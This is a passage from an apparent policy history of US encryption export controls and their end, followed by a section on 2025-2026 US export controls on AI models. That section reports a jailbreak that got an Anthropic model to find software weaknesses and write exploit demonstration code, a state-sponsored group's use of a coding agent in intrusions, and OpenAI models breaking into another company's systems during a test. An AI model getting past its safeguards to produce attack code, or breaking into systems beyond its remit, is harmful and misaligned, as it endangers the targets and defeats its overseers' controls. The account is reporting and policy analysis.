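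The growth of online commerce clearly influenced the earlier steps. Each exception went to an industry that needed to protect transactions, first banks, then insurers and online shops. These exceptions also weakened the case for keeping the rest of the system. Hamre complained that the rules now varied by country, industry and key length, and that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks. He preferred a few simple rules that everyone could understand.

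There is good evidence that industry lobbying also mattered. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy, whose members ranged from Microsoft and America Online to the National Rifle Association. The Bureau of Export Administration dates its "intensive dialogue" with industry to the same month. The White House credited the 1998 changes partly to these talks, and at the 1999 briefing Steinberg named the coalition among the groups officials had worked with. When a reporter asked whether corporate pressure lay behind the new policy, Hamre said no and claimed that his department had written the first draft. Both accounts can be true, since the Defense Department could have written it expecting to lose the argument.

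It might have lost that argument in Congress. In the Wired article *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, McCullagh (1999) doubted that the threat of a House vote was enough, because opponents in the Senate could block the bill and Clinton had threatened to veto it. The vote count supports him. The 258 co-sponsors could pass the bill in the House, but overriding a veto would have taken 290 votes if every member voted. Still, Hamre spent part of the briefing attacking the bill and had asked two House committee chairmen to protect his department from it. He said its main fault was removing serious technical reviews and reports on exports. The September policy kept both while giving industry most of what it wanted, and neither Goodlatte's bill nor McCain's went any further.

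Some of the administration's allies in Congress felt let down. Representative Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania became visibly angry when officials explained the new policy to a group of members on 28 September (Godwin 2000, *Rendering Unto CESA?*).

Competition from abroad explains the direction of the policy better than its timing, because foreign products had been on sale for years. By 1999, though, France and Germany had rejected compulsory escrow, and the administration could no longer expect a worldwide key recovery system. The evidence that foreign competition influenced the October 2000 changes is much stronger, because the Commerce Department said it made them to match the European Union's new rules.

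The lawsuits probably had the most influence on the rules for published source code. The government was seeking a rehearing in Bernstein's case when it announced the new policy. Its draft rules did not exempt source code, which suggests that ending the case was not its main aim. Officials added the exemption after the court had agreed to rehear the case and critics had attacked the draft. No official cited the lawsuit as a reason, so its influence is an inference from the order of events.

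The election may have made the administration more eager to please the industry, but the evidence is circumstantial. Gore was running for president and was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement. McCullagh noted this but pointed out that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and their legal liability for the year 2000 computer bug. Gore had also been announcing encryption policy since 1996.

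None of this fully explains why the security agencies agreed. Hamre gave two reasons. The Defense Department was the largest single user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself, and it would have had to develop new ways of gathering intelligence in any case. He promised to request money for this in the next budget. McCullagh suspected a trade in which police accepted stronger encryption in return for the power to keep their decryption methods secret. If there was such a trade, the police did not get that power from it, because the Commerce Department issued the relaxed rules while the bill containing the power stalled.

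### What the rules still cover

The United States still controls encryption exports through a system that grew out of the January 2000 rules. The Commerce Department's control list covers products with shared keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits. Almost all modern encryption exceeds these 1990s thresholds, so companies depend on exceptions to the controls.

The exemptions from these controls have since widened. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* opened the mass-market category to products with longer keys. Since 2010 companies have been able to classify most ordinary products themselves, and for many of these they send the government only a yearly list. The bureau still reviews some products before export, with a 30-day wait, including certain chips and programmers'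 toolkits, powerful network equipment, unpublished source code, and products with secret or proprietary ciphers. Exporters of some of these must report their sales twice a year, and sales of the most sensitive ones to many foreign governments need a licence.

The list of excluded countries has changed with foreign policy. The United States has removed Iraq, Libya and Sudan but kept Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and in 2025 it began easing its restrictions on Syria. Since 2022 most encryption exports to Russia and Belarus have also needed a licence, apart from some consumer devices and software.

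Published source code is the least restricted. Since March 2021, programmers who post it for anyone to download have not had to notify the government unless it uses a secret or proprietary cipher.

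## Why the controls failed, and what they delayed

For fifty years the United States used export controls to keep encryption from spreading, and Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for forty of them. The legal approach changed little in that time, but by the 1990s the mathematics behind encryption was public, and one skilled person could write a good program that was easy to copy and ran on an ordinary computer. Many countries had people with the necessary skills, and many law-abiding customers wanted encryption.

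### What defeated the controls

Export controls couldn't contain PGP because it was software that people could easily copy. It spread from country to country through Usenet servers, and nobody could have recalled the copies. AT&T's telephone encryption device, by contrast, was hardware made by a single company, which the government could win over with one purchase order. If encryption had stayed in hardware, the controls might have lasted years longer, though foreign factories would still have competed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of how governments handled four earlier technologies, finds that effective controls mostly concern physical things. Vermeer calls controls on information "often necessary but not sufficient".

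The mathematics was public, so foreigners could write encryption software without copying an American program. Eric Young wrote SSLeay in Australia from published material. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why key escrow failed, lists the growth of public knowledge about cryptography first among the four explanations in the earlier literature. Without that knowledge the controls would probably have held for a while, because people who had to invent their own ciphers would have produced flawed ones like Zimmermann's Bass-O-Matic. The NSA seems to have understood this in the 1970s, when it sought legal limits on research. But American secrecy alone could not have worked for long, since IDEA came from Switzerland and the cipher that replaced DES came from Belgium.

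It also mattered that a few people could write a secure program. Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus had businesses to lose, so they obeyed the rules while complaining about them. Diffie and Landau write that the policy assumed software was a finished product from an identifiable, accountable manufacturer, and that it failed when loose groups of volunteers around the world wrote programs. If a secure program had needed hundreds of engineers and a large budget, officials would have faced a short list of companies, most of them American, and could probably have controlled them for as long as the list stayed short.

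If encryption had needed a rare and expensive machine, officials could have controlled the machine, as they already did with supercomputers. In 1997 Congress tightened the limits on selling supercomputers to buyers in countries such as China, the chairman recalled at a House Armed Services Committee hearing (*U.S. Encryption Policy*, 1999). But PGP ran on home computers, which nobody proposed to license. Cheap computers also hurt the policy because students used them to break the 40-bit keys that the rules allowed.

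Even without skilled programmers abroad, foreigners willing to download PGP would have had strong encryption. But a German bank could hardly have built its website on an unlicensed copy of an American product. It could buy from Brokat because Brokat was a German company. The United States could have countered this foreign supply only if other countries able to produce strong encryption had imposed the same controls, and the Wassenaar members would not restrict free software. American economic power had also shrunk. Diffie and Landau note that the United States had a little more than half of the world's economy just after the Second World War, when few foreigners wanted to buy encryption anyway. By 2002 most potential customers for a computer product were abroad.

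Lawful demand explains why the government gave up the controls better than the spread of encryption does, since governments keep many laws that people break. The officials who wrote exceptions for banks, insurers and online shops were responding to law-abiding customers, and so were the 258 members of the House who sponsored Goodlatte's bill. If only foreign armies and drug dealers had wanted encryption, Congress would have had no reason to object to the controls, and they could have continued indefinitely despite the leaks. The situation was close to this before the mid-1980s, while the rules affected only a handful of companies.

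The government was one of the lawful customers, since the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software. But manufacturers had little reason to include strong encryption in products they couldn't export. Diffie and Landau argue that custom-made software had become too expensive, so the government could get secure products only by loosening the controls. This helps explain why the Defense Department came to accept a change that its own intelligence agency had resisted.

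Vermeer puts more weight on consensus. He attributes the NSA's early success to its talks with universities around 1979, which persuaded them that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing research. He thinks the agreement later collapsed partly because officials stopped consulting people outside government, who felt excluded from decisions. Diffie and Landau describe the same talks as a failed attempt to gain legal control. Trust mattered, and the secrecy around the 1990s policy damaged it. But universities gave up little in 1979, when review was voluntary and hardly any company sold encryption. Better consultation might have led the government to relax the controls earlier and in a more orderly way, but it is hard to see how it could have persuaded online shops to accept 40-bit keys.

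### The National Research Council study

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole policy. Its committee of sixteen included a former attorney general, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Martin Hellman, who had invented public-key cryptography with Diffie. Thirteen members received security clearances. Many opponents of the controls expected a committee with so many former officials to support the administration, but in May 1996 it unanimously recommended a different policy.

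The committee's chair, Kenneth Dam, was a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. In *Opening Statement*, Dam (1996) told reporters that the existing policy could "at most delay encryption's spread" and that wide private use was inevitable in the long run. The committee thought the benefits of encryption outweighed the harm to criminal investigations, and that encryption would also help the police and the military by making economic espionage harder and protecting banks, telephone networks and air traffic control.

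The committee also found that the export controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, where it was legal, because software companies were reluctant to develop separate versions for home and abroad. Diffie and Landau add that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that adding encryption to a finished product works badly. They also point out that a company selling a stronger version at home was telling foreign customers that theirs was worse.

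The committee recommended relaxing the controls rather than abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and Tech Monitor reported that it also wanted officials to raise the limit periodically as technology advanced. Under its proposal, foreign customers could have bought stronger products if they agreed to give American authorities the unencrypted text in response to a lawful request. Keeping some controls would reduce the short-term loss of intelligence and give the agencies time to adapt. The committee and the administration therefore disagreed largely about how much delay justified the drawbacks of the controls.

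Dam stood by his committee's 56-bit recommendation after volunteers broke a DES message in June 1997. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Dam (1997) argued that only a determined adversary, such as a well-funded foreign government, could attack DES on a large scale. His committee had been right that DES would soon need replacing, but the EFF's machine showed the next year that he had overestimated how much money an attacker would need.

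Writing for RAND nearly thirty years later, Vermeer similarly concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it, including the people who probably worried the security agencies most. He relies on the Council's report, so his conclusion is not independent evidence, and the report could not cover the last years of the controls. But the rest of the record supports him. Determined foreigners had strong encryption from 1991, while ordinary foreign customers' browsers still used 40-bit keys in 1999.

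Vermeer also says the controls did lasting damage to security. FREAK and Logjam are the familiar examples, and he adds the flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. TETRA's designers had included a weaker encryption option for export.

### Estimates of lost sales

Early in 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 companies including IBM and AT&T, estimated that the controls could cost American firms up to $60 billion in sales in 2000, according to two press reports relayed online by DRG (1996), in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, and Bridges (1996). That was 30 percent of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales. The group counted whole systems because it assumed that customers who couldn't get good encryption would buy the entire system elsewhere. The estimate was an upper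 limit, and it came from companies that wanted the rules changed.

In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated the cost of the controls at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Besides lost sales of encryption products, the total covered slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that companies would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each of these requires a guess about how the economy would have developed under different rules, and the top of the range is almost three times the bottom.

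The institute estimated that a key escrow system would add $44 billion to the damage, or about $9 billion a year, bringing the total to $140 billion. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item posted by McCullagh (1998), asked whether these numbers were just best guesses and noted that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year.

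The government had tried to collect sales figures directly for the market study that the Commerce Department and the NSA finished in 1995. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a Senate committee that officials had sent a questionnaire to about 200 firms and put it on the internet, but only 36 producers had replied. Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, called the response disappointing and concluded that many companies could not or would not put a number on their losses.

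The study found that the effect on makers of general-purpose software had been "minimal so far". Customers chose a spreadsheet for its spreadsheet features, and encryption software made up only 1 to 3 percent of the software market. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of 30 percent of all computer system sales. The study did find harm to companies that sold only security products. They couldn't weaken their encryption without ruining the product, so many of them sold only in the United States. They expected large foreign sales but had never sold abroad and could not estimate them. Some respondents predicted that exports would grow "by orders of magnitude" (quoted in Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History*), but exports were so small that they could still be small after that growth.

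Even an accurate figure for lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economic loss is usually only a fraction of the lost sales, because the workers and equipment can produce something else. If a firm loses a $100 sale that would have required $80 of labour and materials, and those can earn $80 elsewhere, the economy loses $20. The fraction was probably larger for software than for most goods, because an extra copy of a finished program costs almost nothing to make.

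Nobody produced a reliable estimate of the total losses. The evidence best supports real losses for a small group of security companies, little immediate harm to the large software firms, and a risk that foreign rivals such as Brokat would use encryption to win customers for other products. That risk was growing when the rules changed.

### The case for delay

On 1 July 1999, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the House Armed Services Committee that someone had asked him whether he was only trying to hold back a rising tide of technical progress. He had said yes, "but I am trying to keep it from becoming a tidal wave." He wanted time for the security agencies to stay ahead of the change. Eleven weeks later he presented the administration's decision to lift most of the controls.

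At the same hearing, Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, said that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted, including that of foreign adversaries, and that the agency was using it to support American forces in Kosovo. Intelligence is worthless if it arrives too late, she said. On this view, a control that eventually fails can still be worthwhile, because each year of readable messages is valuable. McNamara also valued the export review, through which the NSA learned what companies were selling and to whom.

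The FBI and the NSA admitted that strong encryption products without key recovery were already on sale, but claimed that few people used them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies argued that the government could restrain those products until a new generation with key recovery replaced them. Once foreign governments and American companies had rejected key recovery, the controls could only postpone a loss that the agencies would suffer anyway.

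Critics replied that the delay affected the wrong people. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Congress that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments could get the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people "still do not have strong encryption in the mass-market products they use". Kehl and colleagues quote him to support their view that the controls were no longer very effective by the end of the decade.

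Davidson was right that criminals could get strong encryption, but most of them did not seem to be using it. The FBI director, Louis Freeh, acknowledged in July 1997 that criminal use of encryption had been relatively minimal so far. Dam added that nobody had told his committee of any wiretap that encryption had frustrated. The critics took this as evidence that the police had little need for export controls or key recovery. It also supports McNamara's argument, because it suggests that criminals, like other people, mostly used whatever came with their telephones and computers. If so, a rule that weakened ordinary products could still help investigators and spies, even with PGP freely available.

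The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether that intelligence justified the burden on everybody else. The National Research Council's committee was better placed than most to judge because most of its members had security clearances. It concluded that the country could settle the policy without relying on secret information.

### Encryption after 2000

The rules of January 2000 provide a rough test of how much the controls had held back encryption. If the controls had been the main obstacle, strong encryption should have spread quickly once they were gone. It did spread in banking, online shopping and remote login, where customers or administrators had an obvious reason to want it, but most other communication changed slowly. Blaze noted that as late as 2010, American police hardly ever encountered encryption on a wiretap.

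A later article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the damage to intelligence collection minimal. It argues that very few people used encryption, because it cost extra, was difficult to set up and slowed computers down, while the growth of the internet gave the NSA and similar agencies a "golden age". The article gives no figures, but its explanation fits the history of PGP, which most people found too much trouble even when it was free.

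The controls may still have had some effect after they ended. Diffie and Landau argue that designers need to build security into a system from the start, and much of the software people used in 2005 descended from products designed under the controls. A company whose email program had never encrypted messages had little reason to add encryption. This lasting effect is an inference, and the evidence doesn't separate it from the effects of cost, slow computers and indifference. Those causes would have delayed encryption even without export rules, so the controls were only partly responsible for the delay before 2000 as well.

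The slow uptake weakens both sides' arguments. In the 1990s the FBI and the NSA warned of grave harm if the public got strong encryption, and the harm did not come for more than a decade. And if few customers used strong encryption when companies could freely sell it, the largest estimates of lost sales were probably too high.

The government also chose not to bring the controls back when it had the chance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption, although there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to detect the plot. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. According to Diffie and Landau, this was because the attacks had not changed the facts behind the decision of 2000. The NSA had approved the new rules knowing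 that they would make some messages unreadable.

### How the NSA adapted

The 2000 rules protected some of the NSA's interests. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems are the main target of American interception, and equipment for large networks did not qualify for the easy terms given to retail software. The government also kept its technical reviews, so although the NSA could no longer expect an ordinary foreign company to use weak encryption, it would still learn about many of the products on the market.

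Agencies could also get around encryption without breaking it. The Cipher Brief describes two ways. Some companies encrypt their customers' messages but keep the ability to read them, often for advertising, so the FBI can obtain those messages with a warrant and a foreign intelligence service can steal them. If only the sender and the recipient can read a message, an agency can try to infect one of their devices and read the text there. Infecting devices takes more work than intercepting unencrypted traffic and must be done one target at a time, so it suits investigating a known suspect better than searching the world's communications.

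Another method was to weaken encryption before anyone used it. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The documents showed that the NSA had worked to undermine internet security to make its own spying easier. Vermeer lists attempts to insert back doors into cryptography standards among the methods the government turned to after the export controls ended. Critics had suspected a back door in DES in the 1970s, though nobody has shown that it had one.

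From the agency's point of view, a weakened standard has an advantage over a 40-bit limit because customers do not know about it. The 1992 limit was public, so a careful customer could look for something stronger. Long keys give no protection if somebody can predict them, as Netscape's customers discovered in 1995. A weakened standard also reaches further than an export rule, because companies everywhere follow the same standards, including those that supply American hospitals and banks.

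The disclosures did more to spread encryption than the end of the export controls had. Foreign customers became suspicious of American products, and American companies responded by encrypting more web traffic, offering messaging that only the sender and recipient could read, and encrypting the data on phones automatically. Apple announced automatic encryption for its phones in September 2014, and Google followed a few days later. People no longer had to understand encryption or decide to install it, so it reached users PGP had never attracted. The FBI's director, James Comey, objected that the phones would let people place themselves beyond the law. He asked Congress to make companies keep a way for police with a warrant to get at the data, much as the FBI had wanted before the Clipper chip was announced in 1993.

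## US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of chips used to train AI models, mainly to keep the chips from China. It first tried to control exports of the models themselves in January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on AI chips, data centres and model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

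The rule added entry 4E091 to the department's control list. The entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that total.

BIS wanted to restrict the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a regulation. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS decided that the amount of computing used in training was "a reasonable proxy" for capability. A developer knows how much computing it has used without testing the model. But a developer with more efficient methods could train a better model with less computing and stay below the threshold.

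By default, a company needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country. A licence exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories send weights almost anywhere without applying, as long as the place that stored the weights met certain security standards. Other exporters had to apply, and their chance of approval depended on the destination.

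| Destination | Examples | Could American and allied companies use the exception? | Likely answer to an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | Yes | Approval |
| Most other countries | Israel, Singapore | Yes | Refusal |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | No | Refusal |

An American developer could therefore have run its best model from a secure data centre in Singapore without a licence, but could not have sent the model's weights to Shanghai.

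BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Nearly all advanced chips are made with American software or technology, so Gibson Dunn thought that few closed models would fall outside the rule. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce it, because foreign developers might never hear of the rule or might refuse to apply for a license.

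### The drafters' reasons

BIS based the control on warnings from American intelligence and homeland security officials, who expected advanced models to help with military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and to make it easier for untrained people to build weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice to someone who would otherwise need an expert.

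The drafters also thought these models could improve health care, education and food supply, so they did not want to confine them to the United States. They tried to allow exports of weights to places that could guard them, which is why the exception includes security standards.

BIS applied the licence requirement worldwide because, it said, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries outside the controls to buy chips that they could not import directly. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS considered this risk even greater for weights, since anyone with a copy can send it anywhere immediately.

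### Why the rule left out open weights

Entry 4E091 did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on release policies, quotes BIS as writing that the economic and social benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left officials room to change their minds.

BIS also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations, including its competitors', would have dropped out of the control even if they were above the original threshold. This resembled the foreign-availability test that President Clinton had suspended for encryption in 1996, except that the change was automatic and the open model could be American.

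Most models made by fine-tuning an open model (giving a finished model a little extra training) were also exempt. *The Open Weight Paradox* calculates that the exemption covered virtually all such models, because fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

The essay adds that free-speech law would have been an obstacle to controlling open weights, because courts treat code as speech and would apply their strictest test to a ban on publication. This goes further than the encryption cases. Judge Richey and the Sixth Circuit used a more lenient test for source code, and the ruling that called the licensing rules a prior restraint lost its force as precedent. Weights are also harder to describe as speech than source code, which programmers read. Still, a licence requirement for open weights would have invited a lawsuit like Bernstein's, and BIS avoided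 one by leaving them out of its controls.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement "in the future". It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule until then, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Trump administration made this decision amid protests from industry and allied governments.

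The formal rescission took another 18 months. In mid-2026 the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted, and exporters were unsure which of the older chip controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that companies still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a firm headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023.

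GAO, the congressional auditor that had examined encryption policy in 1993, also issued a decision on BIS's non-enforcement of the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect, because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, but thought it had added to the confusion.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It deleted the three groups of countries, entry 4E091 and the claim over models trained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new control on weights among the main changes. Entry 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

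### The new limit on rented computing power

The November rule dealt with a different gap. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia, and train its own models there. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

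An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The threshold therefore equals 750 such chips. Running continuously at full speed, they would need more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule had used to identify the most advanced models.

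The limit is therefore low enough to cover projects much smaller than training a leading model. It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single company in most of the world import each year without a licence.

The main conditions, as Morrison Foerster and National Law Review (2026) describe them, are as follows:

- BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work or data over a network. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing one customer's work among connected sites.
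- The rule applies to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such customers. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Access through an intermediary counts, so exporters are expected to check who owns a data centre's customers.
- Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for viewers, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

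The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS each month. The threshold and the way BIS adds data centres together could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both.

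### The letter to Anthropic

Five months before the November rule, the Commerce Department had used a much faster method to control two models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

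At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed" letter.

An ordinary export control applies to everyone who exports a product described in published regulations. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which requires only that company to get a licence for particular exports, even if the published rules do not require one. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Anthropic's letter took effect immediately.

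Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. Under the deemed-export rules, this included foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

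The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but not whether an engineer in Seattle is Canadian or American. MIT had the same problem when it distributed PGP.

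Many people also used the models indirectly, through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a sales program or coding tool might send a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5 without the employee choosing a model. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of their staff and users. Its older models, which the letter did not cover, stayed available.

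### What prompted the order

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic learned from officials that it involved a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company later said the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, adds that an American company had taken the concern to senior officials.

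Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

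Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But others can check its claim, because it named the models, some of which came from other developers. If the claim is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. The Commerce Department has not published its own assessment of the report.

Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that someone probably would eventually. It planned to make serious jailbreaks hard to develop, watch for them, and shut them down quickly.

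### How the order ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The requirement for Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because it had only a few known users.

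The Commerce Department amended the order on 26 June and withdrew it four days later. In a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model. The letter also covered deemed exports. It supports Anthropic's statement that day that the controls had been "lifted", rather than the report by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that they had been "relaxed".

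Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but said it was coordinating with the government to expand access.

Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks to officials, and provide computing power for government research.

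Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. No published rule required such approval. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary way for companies to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presented the lack of a set process as the main lesson of the episode.

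Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute, but the companies drafting it will have some influence over how their own products score.

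On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the administration had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appears to be the same case. However, the developer described a request, not a licence requirement.

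### Arguments for and against the order

Anthropic supplied much of the case for the order by saying that Mythos 5 could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, so a serious jailbreak could have given those abilities to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the order but accept that a hostile user with such a model could gain a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

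In November 2025 Anthropic had already disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an earlier Anthropic product, a coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Mayer Brown found that the public record gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

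There is also a case for acting before the facts are clear. On 12 June officials could not be sure of the jailbreak's extent. Anthropic held the weights, so it could turn the model off in an evening and turn it back on later. If the worry was justified, waiting two weeks for experts to study the report might have done harm.

This argument supports a temporary shutdown better than it supports an export control. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order would have let him keep his access if Anthropic had found a way to separate American users from foreign ones. The order also cut off foreign hospitals and banks that used the model to protect their own systems. The department probably chose an export control because export law was the power it had. The June executive order was voluntary, and Anthropic said that Congress should give the government a way to block unsafe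 models through a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for a recall. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not respond publicly, but its later conduct suggests that it did not adopt such a strict standard. It allowed Fable 5 to return after Anthropic had blocked one jailbreak technique, without any claim that others were impossible.

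Graylin and Rosenwasser add that foreign customers learned from the order not to rely on American AI. They describe two releases as responses to it: the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free of export control risk. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected at most the timing and the advertising. Still, companies advertise what they expect customers to care about, as German encryption companies did in the 1990s.

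They also estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. The order locked out a smaller share, because some of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom deemed-export rules do not cover. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

For allied governments, how suddenly the order took effect mattered more than how long it lasted. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, note that businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They also warn against focusing too much on who can use a model and too little on how its developer contains it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into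 the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, which limits on foreign customers would not have prevented.

### Whether remote use is an export

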